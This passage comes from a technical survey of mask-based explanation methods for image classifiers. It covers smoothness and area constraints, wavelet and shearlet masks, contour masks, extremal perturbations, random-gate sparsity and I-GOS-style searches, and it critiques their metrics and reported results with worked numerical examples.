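| Phang and colleagues' mask network | 0.71 | 0.84 |
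| Blob in the centre of the picture | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The coarse grid and the TV penalty each raised soundness greatly and lowered completeness by only two or three points. But a random map was also sounder than the less smooth masks, because a map that supports no label well can't support a wrong one. Phang and colleagues' network returns the same mask whatever the label, so it doesn't search for evidence of wrong labels. When Gupta and colleagues reused their own correct-label mask for every label, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness didn't fall. A high soundness score therefore means little unless the method searches thoroughly for a mask for each label.

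### Why smoothness helps, even without images

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a smoothness constraint can make explanations of a linear classifier sound. The classifier adds up contributions from a list of features, which need not come from an image, and outputs one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Without constraints, a mask can support either label by keeping only the contributions with the right sign. The theorem assumes that the features are in random order and that each mask must keep one unbroken interval of them. Such a mask has a TV of at most 2, because its value changes only at the ends of the interval.

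If 5,500 of 10,000 features contribute +1 and the other 4,500 contribute −1, the total is +1,000, but an unconstrained mask can keep only the negative features and reach −4,500. If the features are shuffled, an interval of 2,500 is close to a random sample, with an expected total of +250 and a standard deviation of at most 50. Its total would have to fall at least five standard deviations below the mean to support the wrong label, so any interval of this length is very unlikely to do so.

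The interval length needed generally grows with 1/γ², where the margin γ (0.1 in this example) measures how clearly the classifier favours its label. If the length is sufficient, then with high probability some interval of that length supports the correct label and none supports the wrong one.

The length of the interval matters as much as the smoothness of the mask. An interval of 100 features has an expected total of +10 and a standard deviation of 10, so about one in six would support the wrong label. A single negative feature also forms an interval with a TV of 2. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a search that combines smoothness with a strong preference for small masks, as most mask searches do. Real photographs also differ from shuffled lists because the evidence for a second class is often clustered.

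That last difference raises a problem for the definition of soundness. Some photographs contain both elephants and zebras, but the classifier gives nearly all the probability to one of them. Gupta and colleagues' search found sensible masks for each animal. If hiding the elephant reveals strong evidence for "zebra", the mask shows something true about the classifier, but it gets a low soundness score because "zebra" had a low probability on the whole picture. Gupta and colleagues leave open how to extend the definition to pictures with several labels.

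Gupta and colleagues' argument for smoothing still has an advantage over the usual one, that smooth masks look more natural to people. They point out that what looks like an artefact may matter to the network, so they judge the mask by the classifier's own probabilities. This avoids part of Carter and colleagues' complaint about methods that favour sensible-looking masks. But if a network relies on fine patterns, even a sound smooth mask will miss them.

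### CartoonX

Evidence often overlaps or borders something irrelevant, such as harp strings in front of the player. A smooth mask has to keep both or remove both. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by masking the image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels.

A wavelet is a small ripple with a certain size, position and direction. Any picture is a sum of wavelets and a coarse thumbnail, each multiplied by a number called a coefficient. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, works by averages and differences. Take a row of four pixels with brightnesses 8, 6, 2 and 2. The left pair averages 7 and the right pair averages 2, so the whole row is described by four numbers:

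- an overall average of 4.5
- a coarse difference of 2.5, since the pairs lie 2.5 above and below that average
- a fine difference of 1 within the left pair
- a fine difference of 0 within the right pair.

Setting the fine difference on the left to zero gives the row 7, 7, 2, 2. This removes the texture in the left half but keeps the edge in the middle. A pixel mask can't do this because the texture and the edge occupy the same pixels.

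CartoonX gives each coefficient a mask value from 0 to 1 and minimises

average change in the classifier's output + λ × (sum of the mask values).

One way to measure the change is the squared difference in the probability of the predicted class. Kolek and colleagues tried several measures and found that the choice made no significant difference to the explanations. The fill is random noise with the same average and spread as the picture's coefficients at each scale. They rejected inpainting because a generative model can put back the evidence that the mask removed.

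Kolek and colleagues' objective contains no total variation (TV) term. A flat area with a clean edge needs fewer wavelets than a scatter of isolated pixels, so the penalty on the number of wavelet coefficients already favours simple pictures, which they call cartoon-like. They present the lack of a smoothness weight as an advantage, but the penalty weight λ remains, and it now controls both how much of the picture is kept and how simple it looks.

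### ShearletX

In the later paper on ShearletX, Kolek and colleagues report two weaknesses of CartoonX. It often leaves blurry areas that are hard to interpret, and the original work never compared it with smooth pixel masks. Their remedy for the blur is a second penalty, on the total brightness of the masked picture. CartoonX with this penalty is called WaveletX. ShearletX also replaces the wavelets with shearlets, whose elongated shape lets a few of them describe a long edge. It maximises

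average class probability − λ₁ × (sum of the mask values) − λ₂ × (sum of the absolute pixel values in the masked picture).

Kolek and colleagues use λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2. The picture turns black wherever it isn't needed for the classification, and colours can shift if the change doesn't affect the class.

In one example, ShearletX kept a harp and removed the child playing it, which suggests that the network could recognise the harp without a player. When a network mislabelled some clothes hangers as "crab" and a football as "iron", ShearletX's explanations showed crab-like and iron-like shapes that the smoother methods had blurred over. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method produces such results.

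Masking shearlets creates few new edges because multiplying a coefficient by a number between 0 and 1 can't make it larger. Near a sharp edge, the coefficients stay comparatively large as the shearlets get smaller, while in a smooth area they fall off quickly, so masking can't turn a smooth area into an edge. Kolek and colleagues' proof for idealised images rests on this argument. The proof covers the picture that people look at, but not the composites used in the search, to which the program adds noise. In practice, ShearletX and WaveletX had moderately higher hallucination scores than smooth pixel masks and far lower ones than unconstrained masks.

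To measure whether the explanation leaves out irrelevant material, Kolek and colleagues introduce the conciseness-preciseness score:

share of the class probability retained / share of the image information retained.

The score divides the share of the probability a mask keeps by the share of the information it keeps, so a mask that keeps 90 per cent of the probability and 10 per cent of the information scores 9. The score was calculated with three measures of information: the entropy of the coefficients, which reflects how many of them carry the picture's energy; the sum of their absolute values; and the sum of the absolute pixel values. ShearletX scored higher than smooth pixel masks and WaveletX on all three measures.

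A weakness of the score is that it can be high even when the mask has lost most of the class. A mask that keeps 20 per cent of the probability and 1 per cent of the information scores 20. Unconstrained pixel masks scored highest on the entropy version, and only their hallucination scores ruled them out. ShearletX also directly penalises one of the three measures of information, the sum of the absolute pixel values, and its penalty on the mask values tends to lower the sum for the coefficients too, while the smooth masks had to keep a fixed 20 per cent of the picture. The comparison supports the claim that ShearletX can discard detail inside a region, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied on what remains.

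The method is slow because it has 49 mask values for every pixel. An explanation for a small network took 54 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for a smooth pixel mask and 8 seconds for WaveletX.

### SSplain

The blood vessels of the retina are too thin for an ordinary smooth mask, which spills over into the background. *SSplain*, published in December 2025, limits the mask to the vessels and smooths it there. The method works on images in which a segmentation step has blacked out everything except the vessels. The classifier sorts these images into no, intermediate or severe retinopathy of prematurity.

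Mask values must lie between 0 and 1, and only vessel pixels, at most half of them, may have a value above zero. Within these limits, the search minimises the classifier's loss on the masked image plus 0.00001 times the absolute total variation (TV). An absolute penalty suits vessels because it is no greater for a sharp drop at a vessel's edge than for a gradual one.

Gradient descent can't easily enforce a cap on the number of pixels, because a pixel with a tiny mask value counts as much as one with a large value. SSplain therefore uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem among a main mask and two copies.

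1. Gradient descent lowers the loss and the TV of the main mask while pulling it towards both copies.
2. The program updates the copies from the main mask. In one it keeps only the largest values, up to the cap, and sets the rest to zero. In the other it clips all values to the range from 0 to 1.
3. It records how far the main mask still differs from each copy and uses this to adjust the pull in the next round.

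The main mask after 50 rounds is the explanation. On 100 test images, SSplain had better insertion and deletion results than nine other methods, and its highest-ranked pixels formed longer connected stretches of vessel. These pixels also matched the wide and twisted vessels that doctors look for, although the objective has no term for width or curvature. Results got worse when either the cap or the TV penalty was removed, or when the cap was lowered below half of the vessel pixels.

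Part of the method's advantage comes from the rule that only vessel pixels can be marked as important. Most of the other methods could give high ranks to black background pixels, which reveal nothing when added to an image. *SSplain* partly corrects for this by also comparing methods at equal amounts of visible vessel, and its method still led in matching wide and curved vessels. The rule also makes the explanation depend on the segmentation, since the mask can't mark a vessel that the segmentation missed.

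The method also worked on simpler pictures with black backgrounds. On handwritten digits, it did best on every test. On small pictures of clothes, it had the best insertion result, but occlusion and a gradient method did better on deletion. Ordinary photographs have no empty background to exclude, so they would need a different rule.

### Extremal Contours

Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, go furthest in restricting the shape. Their mask, published in November 2025, is a single closed region with a smooth outline. The region is star-convex, which means that a straight line from its centre to any point inside never leaves it. The outline is given by its distance from the centre at each angle θ:

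r(θ) = r₀ + a sum of K waves around the circle.

The first wave completes one cycle per turn around the centre, the second completes two, and so on. The search adjusts 2K + 3 parameters: two coordinates for the centre, the basic radius r₀, and a height and a phase for each of the K waves. With the usual K = 5, this gives 13 parameters, compared with 784 in Fong and Vedaldi's grid. A mask with so few parameters can't form a scattered pattern like the one in the linear example.

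A pixel at distance ρ from the centre has the mask value

m = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (ρ − r(θ)))).

The mask is close to 1 inside the outline and close to 0 outside. The published formula has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would keep the outside instead. The sharpness τ rises from 1 to 100 during the search, so the edge starts soft and ends almost binary. The soft edge gives useful derivatives across much of the picture.

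The objective combines preservation and deletion, but compares the network's internal representations of the image instead of class probabilities. The representation should stay similar when only the selected region is visible and change when that region is blurred. Two penalties favour small regions with smooth outlines.

Karimzadeh and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 trained with labels and on DINO, a vision transformer trained without them, using 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO photographs. The table gives the average share of the mask that lay inside the human annotation of the object.

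| Photographs and network | Smooth pixel mask | Contour |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| COCO, DINO | 0.538 | 0.652 |

The contour did better in three of the four cases, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in all four. A compact region also has an advantage in this test whether or not the classifier uses the whole object. A more relevant measure is the correlation between a region's importance in the map and the drop in the prediction after altering that region. For ResNet-50, it was 0.050 for the contour and 0.091 for the smooth mask. For DINO, the contour's correlation was 0.045 in the main results, which Karimzadeh and colleagues emphasise is positive, but −0.033 for the same test in their appendix. With only 100 pictures, the interval around the appendix figure runs from −0.118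 to 0.051, so the data don't show a positive correlation.

The search was stable in the reported examples, where contours that started from nine different places in a picture all moved to the same object. One search took about 9 seconds, compared with 6 for a smooth pixel mask.

The main limitation is the region's shape. A star-convex region can't have a hole or follow a strongly curved object, and the penalty on wiggles favours round shapes, so the method captures long, thin objects poorly. The region also encloses whatever lies between the useful parts, so in a picture with two dogs, one contour has to cover a single dog or include the ground between them. Karimzadeh and colleagues therefore allow several contours, combined by taking the highest mask value at each pixel. Two or four contours often ended up on separate objects, but the user has to choose the number in advance, and in one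 published example four contours still failed to cover the objects.

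## How large the mask should be

A smooth mask can still cover anything from a small detail to the whole image, so the search also needs a limit on size. Phang and colleagues note that a mask network trained without one may keep or remove the entire image. A method can penalize each pixel the mask covers, fix the area in advance, or adjust the limit during the search.

### A price for each pixel

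In the preservation objective, the penalty λ sets how much the score must rise to justify keeping more of the picture. Suppose the best possible masks of one picture reach the scores in the first row below. The other rows subtract a penalty for every tenth of the picture kept.

| Area kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| After a price of 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
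| After a price of 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| After a price of 4 | 0 | −3 | −2 | −5 | −8.5 |

The search returns a mask of 30 per cent of the picture at the lowest area penalty, 20 per cent at the middle one and an empty mask at the highest. It never returns the 10 per cent mask, whatever the penalty, because any penalty low enough to make that mask better than an empty one makes the 20 per cent mask better still. Another picture would have a different first row, so the same penalty would give a different area.

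Fong and colleagues object that the score, the area and the smoothness of a mask are "not commensurate", so nobody can interpret a given set of weights or compare masks made with different weights. A weight's effect also depends on the mask's resolution. Fong and Vedaldi's size weight can add at most 0.078 to the loss on their coarse grid, but with one value per pixel it could add 5.0, more than any change in a probability could offset.

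Karimzadeh and colleagues describe the weight on size as a user's preference and adjust it during the search. They increase it from 1 to 5 as the similarity between the network's representations of the composite and the original rises from 0 to 0.8, so size counts for more once the region preserves the output.

Another weakness of penalizing the sum of the mask values is that a mask can often satisfy the penalty by dimming the whole image evenly, as *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) points out. The classifier may then respond to something that neither the original image nor the fill contains. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) compares this to a person half-blended into a picture of a hallway, who looks more like a ghost than half a person.

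*Med-CAM* (2026), a method for medical images, therefore supplements its area penalty with a penalty of |m − m²| for each pixel, which is 0 when the mask value m is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when m is 0.5. It also penalises total variation. *EXP-CAM* uses the same three penalties because its area penalty alone often produced scattered speckles. Each added penalty solves a problem but has its own weight, which must be balanced against the others.

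### The best mask of a given area

Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations replace the price with a fixed area. Let a be the share of the picture to keep, N the number of pixels and f(m) the raw class score of the composite. The search looks for

m_a = the smooth mask with the highest f(m) among those whose values sum to a × N.

The program repeats this for several areas and compares the results with a threshold f₀, usually the score of the intact picture:

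a* = the smallest a for which f(m_a) ≥ f₀.

The mask for a* is the extremal perturbation. In the example above, a threshold of 6 gives an a* of 20 per cent. A user can also inspect the 10 per cent mask, which no setting of the area penalty would have produced.

To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask values from smallest to largest. It compares them with a template of (1 − a) × N zeros followed by a × N ones, and adds up the squared differences:

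R_a(m) = sum of (sorted mask value − template value)².

For ten pixels and a = 0.3, the template is seven zeros and three ones.

| Mask | Sum of values | Pixels above 0 | Area loss R_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 everywhere | 3 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Three pixels at 0.9, seven at 0.1 | 3.4 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Three pixels at 1, the rest at 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Four pixels at 1, the rest at 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Two pixels at 1, the rest at 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

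The even mask has the right average, but its loss is 7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7² = 2.1. The loss therefore both enforces the area and pushes the values towards 0 or 1. It ignores position, so a mask with any three pixels at 1 and the rest at 0 has a loss of 0, and the class score determines which three. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the program can pass each derivative back to its pixel, as Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"* explains.

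The search maximises f(m) − λ × R_a(m), which again includes a weight, λ. Fong and colleagues argue that this weight is harmless because they make it as large as the computation allows. The mask's area then matches the target almost exactly, and λ has little effect on which mask is chosen. In Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the published implementation, the area loss is an average over pixels and the weight grows from 300 to about 4,900 in 800 steps. By the end, a sharp mask that kept one percentage point too much of the image would lose about 49 points, far more than it could usually gain in class score.

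The last row of the table shows a drawback of this constraint. The search has to find a third pixel even if two are enough for the classifier. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), which explains video classifiers, uses a one-sided loss that counts only the values above the template, so two pixels at 1 have a loss of 0. The paper proves that once every sorted value is at or below the template, the area term no longer affects the search, however large its weight.

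### Max-convolution

Fong and colleagues also avoid a smoothness penalty. They search over a coarse auxiliary mask and spread each of its values over the surrounding pixels with a kernel k, a bump that is highest in the centre. Ordinary blurring averages these contributions, which lowers isolated peaks and so conflicts with the template of zeros and ones. Max-convolution takes the largest contribution instead:

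m(u) = maximum over v of k(u − v) × auxiliary(v).

Suppose a row of five auxiliary values is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the kernel is 1 at the centre, 0.5 one step away and 0 beyond. Blurring gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so no pixel is fully visible. Max-convolution gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.

A lemma guarantees that the resulting mask is smooth. If the kernel changes by at most K per pixel of distance (a Lipschitz constant of K), then so does the mask. Let v be the position that supplies the maximum at pixel u. At another pixel u′, v contributes at most K × (distance from u to u′) less, because the auxiliary value is no greater than 1. The maximum at u′ is at least as large as this contribution, so the mask can't fall by more than K per pixel. Exchanging u and u′ shows that it can't rise faster either. By the same lemma, if k is 1 at its centre, any pixel with an auxiliary value of 1 also has a mask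 value of 1.

The kernel in the published code falls by at most 0.058 per pixel, so a mask made by exact max-convolution would need at least 18 pixels to go from 1 to 0. The search uses a smooth approximation, because a true maximum passes derivatives back to only one position. The lemma doesn't strictly cover this approximation.

Soft edges also keep the area loss above zero. A longer outline has more intermediate values and therefore a higher loss, so the area term favours compact shapes, which Fong and colleagues welcome.

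### Pointing-game results and the effect of area

Fong and colleagues ran the pointing game with two networks on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two datasets of everyday photographs. Grad-CAM is a gradient-based version of class activation maps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
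| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations came first in one column and second or third in the others. The test doesn't score a single extremal mask, because a nearly binary mask has no highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up the masks for four areas and blurred the sum. They chose smaller areas for COCO because its objects are smaller.

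They also expected the best score to rise, or at least not fall, as the mask's area grew. This held for 98.45 per cent of ImageNet's validation images, and they concluded that the network mostly accumulates evidence steadily.

The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because it compares only areas below a*. The masks covered 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the picture, so if a* is 5 or 10 per cent, there are no two smaller areas to compare and the picture cannot fail. About a third of the supplement's examples have an a* this small. If the same share applies to the full set, still only 2 to 3 per cent of the remaining pictures failed. The test does not cover areas above a*, where scores can fall, as they did for the porcupine photograph.

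### Does no smaller mask suffice?

Fong and colleagues claim that a single extremal mask describes a family of others, because any smaller mask must score below the threshold. This follows from the definition of a* only if the search has found the best mask at every smaller area. The program tries just a few areas. If it returns an a* of 20 per cent, the masks it found at 5 and 10 per cent scored below the threshold, but a mask of 12 per cent might have reached it.

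The search may also miss the best mask at an area it tries. The code starts every search from the same fully visible mask, so repeating a search wouldn't reveal a better mask. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, optimized nearly the same objective from different random starts and sometimes got plausible masks that didn't overlap. Unless two such masks score exactly the same, at least one isn't the best.

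The claim also applies only to the smooth masks that the kernel can produce. With the code's default settings, a single fully kept grid point makes a spot where mask values are above one half within a radius of about 23 pixels. This spot covers about 3 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, so the method can't test whether a smaller, sharp-edged detail would be enough.

Trędowicz and colleagues tested extremal perturbations by keeping the top 10 per cent of pixels and interpolating the rest. The average class probability was 24 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for SEAMS, so better selections of the same size exist for that fill. However, the test puts compact regions at a disadvantage because interpolation favours scattered pixels. On a smaller transformer, keeping a box in the centre gave an average of 14 per cent, far less than keeping random pixels.

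Whether a mask is sufficient also depends on what fills the rest of the picture. On ten pictures, the average class probability with SEAMS masks was 0.93 when the rest was blurred and 0.68 when it was grey. For a coucal, a kind of bird, the probability fell from 1.00 with blur to 0.26 with grey. It is safer to read an extremal mask as the smallest one found that reached the threshold with a blurred background, among smooth masks of the listed areas.

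### Which settings remain

The area constraint and smooth masks used by Fong and colleagues remove the trade-off between score, area and smoothness. Fong and colleagues write that these remove all tunable hyperparameters from the optimisation problem, but the code still has a kernel width of 21 pixels, a grid spacing of 7, a maximum blur of 20, a list of areas, a step count and a schedule for the area weight. Most of these are easier to interpret than a penalty weight, since a kernel width is in pixels and an area is in per cent.

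The code measures the mask's area as a percentage of a canvas that extends beyond the picture. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the canvas is 260 by 260, so a mask with a nominal area of 10 per cent can cover 13.5 per cent of the picture if it lies entirely inside it.

The threshold is also a choice. Fong and colleagues use the intact picture's score but suggest that a fraction of it would work too. A fraction of a raw score has no fixed meaning, because adding 100 to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a score of 10 could fall by 1, but the same score raised to 110 could fall by 11.

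Fong and colleagues also show their masks next to those from Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method, which look less stable and form only one connected region. Fong and colleagues attribute this partly to the older method's competing penalties. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the area constraint, because it is by eye and the two sets of masks were made for different networks, VGG16 and GoogLeNet.

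### One network for all areas

Searching separately for each area can select different parts of the picture, so a larger mask need not contain a smaller one. For each picture, Byra and Skibbe instead train a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area and outputs the mask value. The network is an implicit neural representation, meaning its weights store the mask as a function of position. During training, the program draws areas at random between 2.5 and 20 per cent and applies the sorted-area loss to each mask. Similar areas then tend to give similar masks, but the loss does not require a smaller mask to lie inside a larger one.

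The area is a looser target here than in extremal perturbations. Byra and Skibbe average the area loss over pixels and give it a weight of 1, while f is a probability. A sharp mask that exceeds its target area by 10 percentage points therefore incurs a penalty of only 0.1, which is outweighed if the class probability rises by more than 0.1. They nevertheless report that the mask's area followed the requested area more consistently than with extremal perturbations.

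On 752 ImageNet pictures with detailed outlines, an average of 68 per cent of Byra and Skibbe's mask lay on the object, compared with 63 per cent for extremal perturbations. On PASCAL VOC, which has only bounding boxes, their method averaged 44 per cent and extremal perturbations 46 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Training took about three minutes per picture. Byra and Skibbe acknowledge that their method trains a second black box to explain the first.

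They also searched each picture three times, adding a penalty for overlapping with earlier masks. The share of the mask on the object fell from 68 per cent in the first search to 42 in the second and 30 in the third. In a photograph of a boat, the later masks covered water and sky, which were also enough for the network to predict "boat", though a single smallest mask would not have shown this.

### Counting pixels with random gates

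Another remedy for even dimming is to penalize the number of pixels above zero, whatever their values. This count is the L0 norm, while the sum of absolute values is the L1 norm. In the ten-pixel table, the mask of 0.3 everywhere has the same L1 norm as a mask with three pixels at 1 and the rest at 0, but its L0 norm is 10 instead of 3. However, the L0 norm jumps when a value reaches zero and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent cannot use it to adjust the mask.

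Li and Ji (2019), in *Neural Image Compression and Explanation*, solve this by giving each pixel a random gate and penalising the expected count. Their gates follow the hard concrete distribution, which stretches the Concrete distribution used in FIDO and clips the ends. The program draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and computes

s = 1.2 × sigmoid( [q + log(r/(1 − r))] / T ) − 0.1,

m = s, clipped to the range from 0 to 1,

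where q is the pixel's adjustable parameter and T is 2/3. Because s runs from −0.1 to 1.1, the clipped value is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With q = 0, a draw of r = 0.1 gives s = −0.06 and a closed gate, r = 0.5 gives 0.5, and r = 0.9 gives s = 1.06 and a fully open gate. The probability that a gate isn't closed is

P(m > 0) = sigmoid(q + 1.6).

This probability is 0.83 at q = 0 and 0.03 at q = −5. It varies smoothly with q, so the search can minimise the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of visible pixels. Li and Ji also use the formula as a gate's average value in their smoothness penalty, which seems to be a mistake because the average at q = 0 is 0.5.

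The gates solve the dimming problem, but researchers still have to choose how heavily to penalize mask size. Li and Ji tuned this weight for each dataset. On handwritten digits, a weight of 1 gave masks almost identical to the digits, and a weight of 30 left only a few strokes. They used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Caltech256, a collection of larger photographs.

The printed formula sums the penalty over pixels. At a weight of 3, a single visible pixel would then add more to the loss than guessing evenly among ten classes, which gives a classification loss of about 2.3. The program presumably averages over pixels instead, so a published weight is hard to interpret without knowing whether the penalty is summed or averaged.

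Later methods use a modified gate that can be exactly 0 but not exactly 1. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) introduced it, and *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) applies it to the patches of a vision transformer. When explaining an image, *VISION DIFFMASK* takes each gate's expected value instead of a random draw, so the final map is soft again.

### Learned budgets

SEAMS adjusts a budget α during the search instead of fixing the area or penalising individual pixels. It scales the pixel values to average α and then clips them, so the budget is an upper limit on the area. With ten pixels and a budget of 0.3, the scaled values might be 2, 0.5, 0.5 and seven zeros. Clipping the first to 1 leaves an average of 0.2. Across four networks and three kinds of output, Trędowicz and colleagues report average budgets between 1 and 11 per cent.

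A learned budget still needs a penalty on area, here 2 × α. Shrinking the budget by 1 per cent of the picture lowers the penalty by 0.02, enough to offset a squared error of the same size. Starting from perfect preservation, the class probability can therefore drift by up to 0.14 in exchange for that reduction. Trędowicz and colleagues use the same penalty when the output is a transformer's summary of the picture, a list of 384 numbers whose errors are on another scale. Part of the difference between the budgets for a class and for a summary may therefore come from this difference in scale.

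The length of the search also affects how sparse the mask is. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent of pixels, masks from 50 steps preserved an average class probability of 80 per cent, compared with 73 per cent after 500 steps. They explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer of the pixels that the test keeps.

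## Searching for each mask or training a network to draw it

Most soft-mask methods search for each mask separately, running the classifier dozens to thousands of times per picture. Others train a mask network on many pictures so that it can output a mask for a new one in a single pass. A search can get stuck before it finds a good mask, or overfit to its one picture. A mask network is much faster, but its masks reflect its own training as well as the classifier.

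### Why gradient descent stalls

A deletion search can stall at the untouched picture when the same evidence appears twice, as in the two-dogs example. To follow the derivatives there, let a and b be the mask values of the two dogs, and suppose that

score = 0.05 + 0.85 × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)].

This reproduces the earlier scores of 0.9 and 0.05. The derivative with respect to a is 0.85 × (1 − b), which is zero in the untouched picture because b is 1. The derivative with respect to b is also zero there, so only the size penalty remains, at 0.1 per dog.

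Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) point out in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* that in a deletion search, unlike in most optimisation problems, we already know roughly where the score is lowest. It is lowest at a mask of all zeros, which shows only the fill. This mask has the largest possible size penalty, so it isn't the answer, but it shows the direction in which the score must eventually fall.

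Their method, I-GOS, makes use of this direction through integrated gradients. At each step, the program shrinks the current mask m towards zero in 20 equal stages, computes the derivatives of the score at every stage and averages them:

integrated gradient = average over s = 1 to 20 of [derivative of f at the mask (s/20) × m].

For the first dog, the derivative is zero when both dogs are fully visible, 0.43 when both are half faded and 0.81 when they are almost gone. The average is 0.40, more than the size penalty of 0.1, so the search now fades both dogs. Background pixels don't affect the score at any stage, so the penalty keeps them visible. I-GOS uses ordinary derivatives for the size and smoothness penalties.

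A step can also be too short. Fading both dogs to 0.9 would raise the loss from 0.900 to 0.912, while fading them to 0.5 would lower it to 0.79 and removing them would lower it to 0.25. I-GOS therefore starts with a long step and shortens it until the loss falls by at least a set amount. This line search also saves time, since each integrated gradient takes 20 passes through the classifier and I-GOS usually needs 10 to 20 steps, compared with several hundred for Fong and Vedaldi's search.

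Nobody has proved that I-GOS converges, and Qi and colleagues saw it stop at local optima in some cases. But when they ran I-GOS and Fong and Vedaldi's search on the same objective, with three settings of the penalty weights, I-GOS found masks with a lower final loss each time: 0.22 against 0.33, 0.37 against 0.49, and 0.61 against 0.68. These results are stronger evidence for I-GOS than their pictures of masks that landed on a person instead of a yawl, or on grass instead of an impala, because the classifier may really use the person or the grass.

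A better search can also be better at finding artefacts. I-GOS uses a heavily blurred fill, a total-variation penalty, and different random noise added to the picture at each of the 20 stages. Qi and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured deletion scores (lower is better) and insertion scores (higher is better) with the VGG19 network.

| Version | Deletion, 224 × 224 mask | Insertion, 224 × 224 mask | Deletion, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion, 28 × 28 mask |
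|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| No total-variation penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| No noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |
| Fixed step length | 0.039 | 0.502 | 0.091 | 0.540 |

Without the total-variation penalty, the deletion score improved slightly while the insertion score fell sharply. Artefacts would produce this pattern, because they can suppress the classifier's score for a class without marking the evidence for that class. Noise made a large difference only at full resolution, where a mask can form fine patterns. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the mask found with noise covered the legs entirely. The mask found without noise had a worse insertion score, perhaps because breaking each leg at one point was enough to lower the classifier's confidence.

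I-GOS usually failed when the classifier gave the class a probability below 0.01 or when the classifier's prediction was wrong. This is a serious limitation because people often most want explanations for mistakes.

### iGOS++ and paired masks

The broken legs illustrate a general weakness of deletion. Li reports that I-GOS tended to damage important features without covering them completely, especially at high resolution, so the marked region alone often wasn't enough for a confident prediction. The successor to I-GOS, *iGOS++* (2020), adds the preservation test. The search adjusts two masks, one for deletion and one for insertion, and multiplies them to get the final mask. In both masks, low values mark the evidence, so the product marks a pixel if either mask does. Using two masks worked better than adding a preservation term to the objective for a single mask.

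*iGOS++* also changes the smoothness penalty. Bilateral total variation multiplies each difference between neighbouring mask values by a weight that depends on the picture:

weight = exp(−(difference in brightness or colour)² / σ²).

If two neighbouring pixels look the same, the weight is 1 and the penalty applies in full. The weight falls to 0.37 if they differ by σ and to 0.02 if they differ by 2σ. The mask can therefore change sharply at an edge in the picture but not within an even surface. This helps it follow thin objects, but it also pulls the mask's boundary towards visible outlines, even if the classifier doesn't use the whole area inside them.

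Li reports that the new method raised the insertion score from 66 to 73 per cent for 7-by-7 masks, and from 59 to 72 per cent for 28-by-28 and 224-by-224 masks. The search now optimises insertion directly, so some gain was to be expected.

The team applied *iGOS++* to a network that had learned to detect COVID-19 from more than 10,000 chest X-rays. Some masks highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image, while Grad-CAM's coarse map highlighted only the chest area. When the researchers blurred the chest and left only the character visible, the network still classified some patients as having COVID-19. Removing the characters from the data made the trained classifiers work better on new images. The published code, *IGOS pp*, also includes a faster version from 2023 for object detectors.

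Gradient-based searches still miss good masks when the grid is coarse. Li compared I-GOS with beam search, which Shitole and colleagues used to count sufficient regions. Beam search keeps several of the best candidates at each step instead of just one. On a 7-by-7 grid, it found small sufficient regions in significantly more photographs than I-GOS did. Beam search isn't practical for masks with a separate value for every pixel, so high-resolution methods rely on derivatives, even though they can get stuck in a local optimum.

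### Dabkowski and Gal's mask network

Dabkowski and Gal object that searching for a mask for each image is slow and overfits the mask to that image. Suppressing the resulting artefacts requires a strong smoothness penalty, which blurs the mask. They instead train a mask network to minimise their combined preservation and deletion objective over 250,000 ImageNet photographs. The network takes as input a photograph and a class selector, the name of the class to explain.

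The network is a U-Net, which shrinks an image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges it again, restoring finer detail at each stage.

1. A ResNet-50 that has already learned to classify ImageNet computes features at five resolutions. Its weights stay fixed. At the coarsest resolution, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and holds a list of features X.
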